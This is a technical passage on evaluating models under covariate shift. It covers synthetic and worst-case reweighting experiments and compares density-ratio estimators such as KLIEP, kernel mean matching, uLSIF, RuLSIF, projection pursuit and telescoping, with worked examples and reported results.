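Kimura and colleagues, however, set the mean and variance of the number of likes in each sample, so they selected on the label, and this experiment does not test covariate shift. Their covariate-shift tasks compare data from different years. In one, a model chose which of four sets of items completes an outfit. With ordinary training, it was right 92.4% of the time on outfits from 2013 and 85.5% on outfits from 2017. The better of two weighting schemes raised the 2017 figure to 86.5%. This shift is natural, and taste may have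 changed as well as the clothes.

Mixing two datasets also produces graded shifts. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes a series of 100 test sets of 250 examples each, ranging from entirely dataset A to entirely dataset B. The experimenter knows the proportions but not the density ratio, and $p(y\mid x)$ may change across the series because the same input can have different label distributions in A and B.

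Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied mixing to human ratings of chatbot answers. They varied both the share of target conversations in the source sample and the raters' demographics, and measured the shift with the Sinkhorn distance, an easier-to-compute variant of the Wasserstein distance. They also simulated raters dropping out. On a dataset of real safety ratings, the 95% interval around the plain average of source ratings never contained the true target average. Their own method, which combines estimated weights with a model that predicts ratings, had 86% coverage across the simulated conditions.

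### Many random shifts

Tilting the data in only one direction can miss the direction that matters. *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) instead draws many weighting functions at random. Each is positive, averages 1 over the source and depends only on $x$, so each produces a different population with the same $p(y\mid x)$.

He and colleagues use these populations in training. Suppose the outcome depends on an input $S$ through a curve, and another input $V$ is related to $S$ but adds no further information about the outcome. A straight-line model can't fit the curve, so it uses $V$ to reduce some of the resulting error. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data and the weights, the coefficient of $V$ varies more across the random populations than that of $S$. Their method draws new weighting functions at every training step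 and penalises reliance on inputs with unstable coefficients.

They report the mean, the spread and the worst result over ten test populations. In one simulation with ten inputs, ordinary training had a mean squared error of 0.58 on average and 1.15 in the worst population. One version of their method reduced these to 0.42 and 0.62. In a simulation with a stronger curve, however, a simpler method that grouped the training data into clusters had a slightly lower average error than their method. A tester could apply the same random weights to a finished model's test losses to get a range of scores instead of one.

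### Searching for the most harmful shift

Random shifts can still miss a rare shift on which a model performs badly. It is more direct to search for the reweighting that most increases the model's expected loss, within a stated limit on the size of the shift. Without that limit, the result would be useless because all the weight would go to the inputs with the highest expected loss.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) sets the limit as a share of the sample. For instance, the tester can look for the half of the sample on which the model does worst. In the hospital example with 1,000 patients, that half consists of all 200 older patients and 300 younger ones, and the model's error rate on it is 11%. The error rate is 15% on the worst 30% of patients and 20% on the worst 20%.

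The selection has to use the expected loss for each kind of patient instead of each patient's actual loss. Otherwise the worst 8% would be the 80 patients on whom the model erred, and the error rate would be 100%. With many inputs, a second model has to estimate the expected loss, and Subbaswamy and colleagues derive a correction that reduces the effect of the second model's errors on the result.

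The tester can also let some variables change while holding the distribution of others fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues did this for a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They kept demographics and disease rates fixed and varied which patients had a certain laboratory test. At the original hospital, 11% of patients had the test. In the 39% of the sample on which the model did worst, 23% had it, the same share as at a second hospital with similar patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was roughly equal to the estimated worst case. This result is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and a worst case may not predict accuracy well in general.

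Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that it is hard to choose a sensible share of the sample. In their example, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. For any share below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They instead limit the size of a tilt, which adds a number to the log-odds of each variable that may change. The vector $\delta$ of these numbers must have length at most $\lambda$.

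One could search for the worst $\delta$ by maximising the reweighted loss, but such a search tends to find tilts that look harmful only because of chance in the sample. Thams, Oberst and Sontag therefore approximate the loss near zero shift by a quadratic,

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

where $g$ and $H$ come from covariances that the tester can estimate on the source without any density ratios. For a tilt on one variable, $g$ is the covariance between that variable and the loss. In the hospital example the approximation is $8\%+2.4\%\,\beta+0.72\%\,\beta^2$. At $\beta=1$ it gives 11.1%, which is almost exact, and at $\beta=2$ it gives 15.7% instead of 14.7%. At $\beta=3$ it gives 21.7%, more than any mix of ages could produce, so the method suits only small shifts.

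They tested it on a model that classifies gender from artificial face images, produced by a network that takes attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick as instructions. The tilt had 31 components, and the model's original accuracy was 91.2%. These are averages over 100 samples with $\lambda=2$:

| Search method | Predicted accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted loss | 82.1% | 88.9% |
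| Quadratic approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The reweighting search predicted that a shift would lower accuracy by 9 points when the actual drop was 2, and the quadratic search found a more harmful shift in 96% of the samples. Reweighting was worse only at searching, since both methods were about equally good at estimating accuracy under the shift that the quadratic search had found. One such shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. At $\lambda=8$, the average drop was 23 points.

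### Inputs outside the dataset

Even a search for the worst case will miss failures on inputs that the dataset lacks. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of events in an intensive care unit that an emergency department never records. A strong tilt also has too few distinct records to draw on, even within the range of the dataset, because as $\beta$ grows, the target consists increasingly of copies of the few most extreme records.

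Experimenters can create larger shifts with simulated data, because a formula can label any input. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, trained classifiers on 20,000 examples with normally distributed inputs, then moved or stretched the distribution for testing. One of their shifts moves the mean by three standard deviations. The second moment of the weights is then $e^9$, or about 8,100, so weighting the 20,000 source examples would give an effective sample size of two or three. In two dimensions, the best classifier's accuracy fell by at most about 2%, while in four dimensions most classifiers' performance fell by more than 25%. However, Bayram and Ahmed used smooth formulas to generate the labels, and real labels may behave differently outside the observed range.

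An experimenter can create a shift in real data by keeping some inputs out of training. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the movements of road users, re-splits existing recordings by a chosen characteristic and reserves one end of that characteristic's range for testing. This tests extrapolation, but it leaves too little overlap between training and test inputs for importance weighting.

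### Shifts that satisfy the assumption by design

*A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) presents a significance test for whether $p(y\mid x)$ differs between two samples. It uses the tilted airfoil data as a case where $p(y\mid x)$ is known to be the same in both samples, because tilting on $x$ leaves it unchanged.

The same property makes a tilt an easy test of importance weighting. With exact weights, the weighted score must match the target score apart from sampling error, so success on the airfoil data is evidence only about sampling error. The test is harder if the method has to estimate the weights, but it still can't show what happens when $p(y\mid x)$ changes. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) shows how much a favorable simulation can overstate a method's benefit. Its method adjusts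 prediction intervals for a tilt that affects inputs and outcomes together. When the simulated data matched the method's assumptions and the target inputs were informative about the shift, the intervals were about 30% shorter than with weighting alone, and coverage stayed close to the intended level. In other simulations the method lost a substantial amount of coverage, and on real data it had no consistent benefit.

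Kimura and colleagues cite a finding that robustness to artificial shifts doesn't correlate with robustness to natural ones. The artificial shifts they list are added noise, geometric distortions and deliberately misleading images. These all alter individual inputs, so the finding doesn't directly apply to reweighting.

An experimenter can break the assumption on purpose by letting selection depend on more than $x$. Suppose 25% of the older patients in a dataset are readmitted. If the experimenter keeps every readmitted patient and a random half of the others, the odds of readmission double for every kind of patient, and the rate among older patients rises to 40%. The mix of patients within each outcome stays the same, so this is label shift.

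Selecting on an attribute hidden from the model has a similar effect. Suppose half of the older patients are frail, and readmission rates are 40% for the frail and 10% for the rest. Keeping all the frail patients and a quarter of the others makes 80% of the older group frail and raises its readmission rate from 25% to 34%. For a model given age but not frailty, $p(y\mid x)$ has changed. The same thing happened in the face experiment, where the tilts changed how common baldness was among men and among women, and therefore how strongly a bald head in an image indicates a man.

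In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this harder kind from 200 datasets. They fit a linear or logistic model to half of each dataset and pick one of its coefficients to distort. Then they use the examples' features and labels to rank them by how strongly each would push that coefficient in the desired direction. They add examples from the top of the ranking until the coefficient has grown, shrunk or changed sign as intended. Finally, they train a model on the selected examples and test it on the untouched other half of the dataset. Across about 15,500 such training sets, the average drop was 0.18 to 0.24 in AUC for classification and 0.35 to 0.45 in $R^2$, the share of variation explained, for regression. These averages overstate the typical harm, because they discarded every training set that lowered performance by less than 0.1.

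Neither weights based on $x$ nor random sample weighting can undo this selection, because every reweighted version of the biased sample contains the same distorted relation. The benchmark also shows that a setting meant to control the strength of the shift needs checking. Selecting a smaller part of the data or distorting a more important input reliably increased the damage, but requesting a larger change in the coefficient did not, probably because changing one coefficient also changed the others.

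## Estimating the density ratio from unlabelled deployment data

An experimenter who creates a synthetic shift can compute the weights from the sampling rule. In a real deployment nobody knows the rule, so the tester has to estimate the density ratio $w(x)$ from $n_S$ source inputs and $n_T$ target inputs, without using labels. Target inputs are usually plentiful, while the cost of labelling keeps the source sample small.

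One simple case can serve as a check on the methods. Let the source be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. Then

$$w(x)=\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}}=e^{\,x-1/2}.$$

An input at 0 has a weight of 0.61, one at 2 has a weight of 4.5, and one at 3 has a weight of 12.2. Given large samples, a good method should return something close to this curve.

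### Estimating two densities and dividing

The most direct approach is to estimate both densities and divide one by the other. Kernel density estimation, for example, estimates a density by putting a small bell curve on every data point and averaging the curves.

The division magnifies errors. At $x=3$ in the check, the target density is 0.054 and the source density is 0.0044. Underestimating the target density by 0.002 lowers the ratio from 12.2 to 11.7, while underestimating the source density by the same amount raises it to 22.2. The largest weights tend to occur where the source density is small, and there the tester also has the fewest source examples to estimate it from.

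Extra inputs make the densities harder to estimate, but the ratio can stay simple. Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues (2009) note in *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation* that the sample size needed for a kernel density estimate of a given quality grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose each record in the check also contains 19 independent inputs whose distribution is the same in both populations. Each density is then a function of 20 variables, but the 19 extra factors cancel and the ratio is still $e^{x-1/2}$. The methods below estimate the ratio without estimating either density.

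### Training a classifier to separate source from target

The tester pools the two samples, marks each input with the population it came from, and trains a classifier to predict the probability $c(x)$ that an input came from the target. In the pooled data, the odds at $x$ depend on the sample sizes as well as on the densities:

$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}=\frac{n_T\,p_T(x)}{n_S\,p_S(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

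With 100 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs in the check, the odds at $x=0$ are 6.07, and multiplying by 100/1,000 gives the correct weight of 0.607. Without this correction, a plain weighted average would be ten times too large, but a self-normalised score would be the same.

Logistic regression can represent the log odds in the check exactly, because it models them as a linear function of $x$ and their true value is $x-\tfrac12+\log(n_T/n_S)$. For more complicated ratios, the tester can add nonlinear features or use another classifier. The tester knows which population each input came from, so they can tune the classifier with ordinary cross-validation.

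The weights depend on accurate probabilities, however, and a classifier can separate the two samples well while giving inaccurate probabilities. With equal sample sizes, raising the probability from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) uses this method with a neural network and rescales the ratio so that it averages 1 over the reference sample, which serves as the source. The checks include whether the probabilities are calibrated, whether the result is stable across several networks, and whether the reweighted reference data reproduce the target data.

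### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching assigns a weight $w_i$ directly to each source example. It uses the Gaussian kernel, a bump of width $\sigma$ around each point:

$$K(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Averaging the bumps around all target inputs gives one smooth surface, and a weighted average of the bumps around the source inputs gives another. The method chooses the weights that bring the two surfaces as close together as possible. Multiplying out the squared distance between them leads to a quadratic program:

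$$\min_{w}\;\tfrac12\sum_{i,i'}w_iw_{i'}K(x_i,x_{i'})-\sum_i w_i\kappa_i,\qquad \kappa_i=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\sum_{j}K(x_i,x^T_j),$$

subject to $0\le w_i\le B$ and $\big|\sum_i w_i-n_S\big|\le n_S\,\varepsilon$. Here $x_i$ runs over the source inputs and $x^T_j$ over the target inputs. The second sum favours source examples with many target inputs nearby. The first sum limits the total weight on source examples that lie close together. With unlimited data, the solution is the true density ratio.

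Choosing $\sigma$, $B$ and $\varepsilon$ is difficult. Because the method produces weights only at the source inputs, the tester can't evaluate them on held-out inputs. The tester also can't pick the settings that give the prediction model the lowest error, because ordinary cross-validation measures error on the source, and importance-weighted cross-validation needs the weights to be fixed already. In *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) mention a popular rule that sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between examples, but see no strong justification for it.

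If $\sigma$ is too small, the method can fail to correct for the shift. When the bumps are much narrower than the gaps between points, they hardly overlap, so every $\kappa_i$ is close to zero. The program then mostly minimises $\sum_i w_i^2$, which gives every example nearly the same weight.

### KLIEP

In 2007, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, proposed a method that estimates the whole function $w(x)$ and comes with its own tuning procedure. They called it the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP. It models the ratio as a sum of bumps,

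$$\hat w(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{b}\alpha_\ell\,K(x,c_\ell),\qquad \alpha_\ell\ge0,$$

centred on up to 100 randomly chosen target inputs $c_\ell$. The ratio is large where target inputs are common and source inputs rare, and the model needs most of its bumps there.

If $\hat w$ were exact, $\hat w(x)\,p_S(x)$ would equal the target density. KLIEP minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

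$$\mathbb{E}_T\!\left[\log\frac{p_T(x)}{\hat w(x)\,p_S(x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_T[\log w(x)]-\mathbb{E}_T[\log\hat w(x)].$$

The first term doesn't depend on the coefficients, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average log weight of the target inputs:

$$\max_{\alpha\ge0}\;\frac1{n_T}\sum_{j}\log\hat w(x^T_j)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\frac1{n_S}\sum_i\hat w(x_i)=1.$$

The constraint is necessary because without it, multiplying every weight by a large number would always improve the result. It also matches the true weights, which average 1 over the source.

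To compute the solution, let $A$ be the matrix with entries $K(x^T_j,c_\ell)$, and let $b_\ell$ now stand for the average of the $\ell$-th bump over the source inputs. Starting from positive coefficients, the algorithm repeats four steps until they settle:

1. Take a small step uphill, $\alpha\leftarrow\alpha+\eta A^\top(1/A\alpha)$, dividing element by element.
2. Restore the average weight to 1 with $\alpha\leftarrow\alpha+(1-b^\top\alpha)\,b/(b^\top b)$.
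3. Set negative coefficients to zero.
4. Divide $\alpha$ by $b^\top\alpha$, since the third step may have changed the average.

The problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

The tester chooses the width $\sigma$ by cross-validation over the target inputs. For each candidate width, the tester splits these inputs into, say, five parts, fits KLIEP on all but one, and averages $\log\hat w$ over the part left out, repeating this for each part. The tester then keeps the width with the highest average score. Every fit uses the whole source sample, which helps when labelled examples are few.

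One sentence in the 2007 paper says to choose the model that minimises this score, and Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) repeat it in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. This is a slip, because the pseudocode in the 2007 paper picks the maximum, and Tsuboi and colleagues also say to maximise. In the check, candidates of the form $e^{ax-a^2/2}$, which all average 1 over the source, have an expected score of $a-a^2/2$. No weighting ($a=0$) scores 0, the true ratio ($a=1$) scores 0.5, and a gross overcorrection ($a=3$) scores −1.5, so minimising the score would select the overcorrection.

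Tsuboi and colleagues replaced the sum of bumps with the exponential of such a sum, which is always positive. Their version needs only the average of each feature over the target inputs, so it can process a million of them in one pass without storing them. If the only feature is $x$ itself and there is no penalty on the coefficient, the best fit makes the weighted source mean equal to the target mean. In the check, that gives exactly $e^{x-1/2}$.

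### Least-squares fitting

Kanamori and colleagues fit the ratio by least squares. It may seem impossible to minimise the squared distance to an unknown function, but the unknown part drops out:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w-w)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S[\hat w^2]-\mathbb{E}_T[\hat w]+\text{constant},$$

because averaging $\hat w\,w$ over the source is the same as averaging $\hat w$ over the target. For a model $\hat w(x)=\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\varphi_\ell(x)$, the tester computes

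$$H_{\ell\ell'}=\frac1{n_S}\sum_i\varphi_\ell(x_i)\varphi_{\ell'}(x_i),\qquad h_\ell=\frac1{n_T}\sum_j\varphi_\ell(x^T_j),$$

and minimises $\tfrac12\alpha^\top H\alpha-h^\top\alpha$ plus a penalty on large coefficients.

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) uses the penalty $\lambda\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell$ and requires every coefficient to be non-negative. An algorithm can trace its solutions for all values of $\lambda$ in one sweep, but Kanamori and colleagues found that numerical errors build up along the way. They therefore recommend a simpler version, unconstrained LSIF (uLSIF). It drops the sign requirement, uses the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell^2$, and has a closed-form solution:

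$$\hat\alpha=\max\big(0,\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}h\big).$$

The maximum sets any negative coefficients to zero. The leave-one-out cross-validation score also has a closed form, so trying many values of $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ takes little compute. The score is the least-squares objective, so here lower is better.

The check can be done by hand with the functions 1 and $x$. Over the source, their squares average 1 and their product averages 0, so $H$ is the identity matrix. Over the target, both functions average 1. With no penalty, the solution is $\hat w(x)=1+x$. This straight line is a crude approximation. It gives a weight of 3 at $x=2$, where the true weight is 4.5, and negative weights for $x$ below −1. Adding $x^2$ changes the estimate to $(1+x)^2/2$, which is within half a percent of the true weight at $x=2$ but gives 8 instead of 12.2 at $x=3$. Using non-negative bump-shaped functions with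 non-negative coefficients rules out negative weights.

The penalty shrinks large weights most. In the hospital example, a separate coefficient for each age group gives the exact weights of 0.375 and 3.5 when $\lambda=0$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the weights become 0.33 and 2.33. This lowers the self-normalised estimate of the model's error from 15.5% to 14.5%.

KLIEP, least-squares fitting (LSIF), kernel mean matching and the classifier belong to one family. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori built a framework for them around the Bregman divergence, which uses a convex function $f$ to measure how far $\hat w$ is from $w$. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (Nagumo and Fujisawa, 2025) gives $f$ as $t\log t-t$ for KLIEP, $(t-1)^2/2$ for LSIF and kernel mean matching, and $t\log t-(1+t)\log(1+t)$ for the classifier.

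The second derivative of $f$ determines how heavily the loss penalises a small error at each size of weight. Least squares penalises an error of 0.1 equally whether the true weight is 1 or 10. KLIEP penalises it a tenth as much at 10 as at 1, and the classifier's loss (with equal sample sizes) a fifty-fifth as much. Of the three, least squares therefore gives the most priority to accuracy on large weights, which have the most influence on a test score.

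### The relative density ratio

All these methods struggle when the ratio has very high peaks. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, estimate a flatter function, the relative density ratio that SHIFT15M also uses:

$$r_\alpha(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{\alpha\,p_T(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_S(x)}=\frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x)+1-\alpha}.$$

Its upper bound of $1/\alpha$ holds even where $w$ has no maximum. In the check with $\alpha=0.5$:

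| $x$ | True ratio $w$ | Relative ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 33.1 | 1.94 |

Their method, RuLSIF, needs only one change to uLSIF. The matrix $H$ becomes a weighted average of a matrix computed from target inputs, with weight $\alpha$, and one computed from source inputs, with weight $1-\alpha$. The solution is still $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}h$, and setting $\alpha=0$ gives uLSIF without the step that removes negative coefficients. In simulations with 300 examples from each distribution, the estimates tended to improve as $\alpha$ grew. But the relative ratio becomes almost constant as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and at 0.95 it was often too flat to show that two distributions differed.

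Relative weights are more stable, but they bias a tester's estimate because the weighted source doesn't match the target distribution. With $\alpha=0.5$ in the check, the weighted source is centred on 0.5, halfway between the two populations. In the hospital example, the predicted error would be 11.2% with relative weights, while the true error is 15.5%.

Liu and colleagues remove this bias by converting the relative ratio back. They estimate $r_\alpha$, cap the estimate so that no final weight can exceed a limit $D$, and then compute

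$$\hat w(x)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\hat r_\alpha(x)}{1-\alpha\,\hat r_\alpha(x)}.$$

The cap is important because the conversion magnifies errors near the upper bound. At $x=3$ the relative ratio is 1.85. An estimate of 1.90 is less than 3% too high, but it converts to a weight of 19 instead of 12.2.

Their work fills a gap in the theory. The 2008 analysis of KLIEP proved that its error shrinks only slightly more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, but it assumed that the ratio lies between two positive constants. Even $e^{x-1/2}$ fails that condition at both ends. Liu and colleagues require only that the weights have a finite $m$-th moment for some $m$ above 2, along with a bounded input space and a smooth relative ratio. If $s\ge\tfrac12$ measures that smoothness, their error bound shrinks like

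$$n^{-\frac{s}{2s+1}\left(1-\frac4m\right)},$$

where $n$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each population. The bound therefore guarantees convergence only when $m$ is above 4. Even with all moments finite and $s=1$, the rate only approaches $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes about eight times as many inputs.

They also show that training a regression nearly as efficiently as with known weights requires the number of unlabelled inputs to grow like the number of labelled ones raised to the power $1+1/(2s)$. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would require about 32,000 unlabelled inputs from each population when $s=1$, and a million when $s=\tfrac12$.

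### How the methods compared in 2007

Sugiyama and colleagues first compared the methods on normally distributed data with 1 to 20 inputs, using 100 source and 1,000 target examples. The source and target means differed by 1 in the first input only, so the true ratio was $e^{x_1-1/2}$ regardless of the number of inputs. They ran 100 trials per setting and measured the squared error of the estimated weights after scaling them to sum to 1. Estimating the two densities separately produced errors that rose sharply with the number of inputs. KLIEP, kernel mean matching and logistic regression tended to have smaller errors with suitable kernel widths. With widths chosen by cross-validation, KLIEP was significantly more accurate than logistic regression.

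Tsuboi and colleagues found a different ranking in a similar test, in which the target was also narrower than the source. Logistic regression and their exponential version of KLIEP were slightly more accurate than the original KLIEP. Unlike the original, both had a penalty on large coefficients, tuned by cross-validation. The ranking may therefore depend as much on tuning as on the objective.

The second 2007 experiment is the one on nine benchmark datasets, each with 7 to 21 inputs and a mild synthetic shift in one of those inputs. Sugiyama and colleagues trained models on the weighted source examples and measured their error on the target. In this table, an error of 1 is what a model trained without weights achieved:

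| Source of the weights | Average error | Range across datasets | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.94 | 0.86–0.99 | 9 of 9 |
| Separate density estimates | 1.07 | 0.87–1.22 | 2 of 9 |
| Logistic regression | 1.06 | 0.92–1.30 | 5 of 9 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.01 | 2 of 9 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.86–1.12 | 6 of 9 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 1 | 1.20 | 0.87–1.95 | 4 of 9 |

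On average, separate density estimation and logistic regression gave worse results than ignoring the shift. Kernel mean matching helped slightly at a kernel width of 0.3, made results considerably worse at 1, and changed almost nothing at 0.01, probably because kernels that narrow hardly overlap. A modeller without target labels would have had no reliable way to choose 0.3.

KLIEP's improvement was consistent but modest, averaging 6%, while the error typically varied by about 35% from one trial to the next. The comparison left out exact weights, which could have been calculated from the sampling rule, so it doesn't show how much improvement was possible. The experiment evaluated models trained with the estimated weights, but it also didn't test whether a reweighted test loss would have predicted their target error.

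### Projection pursuit and neural estimators

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*, try to overcome a weakness of KLIEP and uLSIF, which need rapidly growing numbers of basis functions as inputs are added. They approximate the ratio by a product of curves,

$$\hat w(x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}f_k(a_k^\top x),$$

each of which depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. In the 2007 test with normal data, one curve is enough at any dimension, since the ratio depends only on $x_1$.

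The algorithm starts with $\hat w=1$. In each round it searches for the direction $a_k$ and the curve $f_k$ that most reduce the least-squares objective when the current estimate is multiplied by $f_k$. For a given direction, the coefficients of the curve have a closed form like uLSIF's, and gradient descent adjusts the direction. The algorithm stops when the objective on held-out inputs no longer improves.

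Wang and colleagues tested the method on regression datasets with a much stronger shift than that of 2007. Along a random direction, an example one standard deviation above the mean had a 98% chance of entering the training set, and one a standard deviation below had a 2% chance. These are average errors over 15 runs, for models trained with each set of weights:

| Dataset | No weights | uLSIF | KLIEP | Classifier | Neural network | Projection pursuit |
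|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.544 | 0.525 | 0.531 | 0.535 | 0.806 | 0.514 |
| Billboard Spotify | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.565 | 0.579 | 0.822 | 0.559 |
| Cancer mortality | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.660 | 0.661 |
| Computer activity | 0.278 | 0.668 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.301 | 0.199 |
| Diamond prices | 0.231 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.183 | 0.360 | 0.133 |

Projection pursuit reduced the error on all five datasets, substantially on two of them. The classifier also reduced the error on all five, unlike logistic regression in 2007. Estimated weights sometimes increased the error, though. uLSIF more than doubled it on the computer activity dataset, and the neural network did worse than no weighting on four datasets.

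In another test, Wang and colleagues used two correlated vectors of 20 numbers each and 5,000 examples. They estimated the average logarithm of the ratio, whose true value is about 10.2. They report that uLSIF was off by 10.2, so it detected practically no difference between the distributions. The classifier was off by 7.2 and projection pursuit by 3.0.

Score-based neural estimators connect the two distributions by a continuous path of intermediate ones and add up the changes in log density along it. Each step requires evaluating the network. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) reduces the number of evaluations to one. When the average log ratio was 10, one version of its method had a mean squared error of 0.09 and took about a twentieth of the time of an older method, DRE-∞, which needed 100 evaluations to reach 0.02. When the distributions were much further apart, with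 an average log ratio of 40, the one-step version's error was 456, compared with 3.3 for DRE-∞.

*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) goes back to modelling both densities. It uses continuous normalising flows, which are neural networks that gradually transform simple noise into data, and computes the ratio of two flows' densities in a single simulation instead of evaluating each density separately. It applies the method to compare gene activity in individual cells under different experimental conditions.

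## When the estimated ratio is wrong

An error in the estimated density ratio becomes an error in the predicted score, and it matters most on inputs where the model does badly. Write $r(x)$ for the model's expected loss on input $x$, and $\hat w$ for a ratio that the tester has estimated on separate data. The plain weighted score then has the bias

$$\mathbb{E}_S[\hat w\,\ell]-R_T=\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w(x)-w(x))\,r(x)\big].$$

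In the hospital example, the true weights are 0.375 for younger patients and 3.5 for older ones. The model errs on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and the target risk is 15.5%. If the tester underestimates the older patients' weight by a fifth, at 2.8, the estimated risk falls to 12.7%. Underestimating the younger patients' weight by a fifth lowers the estimate only to 15.2%.

For a self-normalised score in a large sample, the bias is

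$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w(x)-w(x))\,(r(x)-R_T)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_S[\hat w(x)]}.$$

The two mistakes now each move the prediction by about 0.7 points, in opposite directions, because only the ratio between the two weights matters. The effect of a mistake in an input's weight depends on how far the model's loss on that input is from its average loss on the target distribution.

More data removes this bias only slowly. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) notes that weighted training performs poorly unless the estimated ratio converges almost as fast as a correct model with a few parameters would. According to *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022), the usual confidence interval around a weighted test score is valid only if the error in the weights shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$,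 and the error of flexible machine-learning estimators shrinks more slowly. If it shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, going from 1,000 to a million examples divides the standard error by about 32 but the bias by only 10, so the interval narrows around a wrong value.

### The density chasm

A method can separate two samples well but estimate their density ratio poorly, and this mismatch is greatest when the samples are far apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem.

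Some large errors in the weights barely increase the logistic loss, so training does little to correct them. With equal sample sizes, suppose a target input has a true weight of 10,000, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9999. A classifier that assigns it 0.999 gets the weight wrong by a factor of ten, but its loss on that input rises only from 0.0001 to 0.001. The tester needs the weights of source inputs, where the same problem occurs at probabilities near zero. All the source probabilities are tiny, and self-normalising scales up the resulting weights, so a source example's share of the score changes tenfold depending on whether the classifier assigns it 0.001 or 0.0001.

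Rhodes and colleagues showed how an estimated density ratio can be wrong using two normal distributions with the same mean, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other a million times narrower. Their classifier had the correct form and only one free parameter, but with 10,000 samples from each distribution, its estimate of the ratio was far from the true value. Only about one draw in 640,000 from the wide distribution falls in the central interval that contains 95% of the narrow one. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

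In their experiments, the problem appeared once the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeded about 20 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). It can also occur at smaller divergences, as with the two normal distributions above, which are only about 13 nats apart.

Their remedy, telescoping, splits one easy classification problem into several hard ones. Call the target $p_0$ and the source $p_m$, and write

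$$w(x)=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}.$$

1. Pair target inputs with source inputs at random and mix each pair, for example as $x_k=\sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\,x_0+\alpha_k x_m$. Letting $\alpha_k$ rise from 0 to 1 produces a chain of intermediate datasets.
2. Train a classifier on each pair of neighbouring datasets. They overlap heavily, so the classifier can't do well without accurate probabilities.
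3. Multiply the estimated ratios.

On the two normal distributions, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On correlated normal data with 320 variables, telescoping stayed accurate up to about 80 nats, while the single classifier failed above 20. Both tests were favourable because the individual ratios had the right mathematical form.

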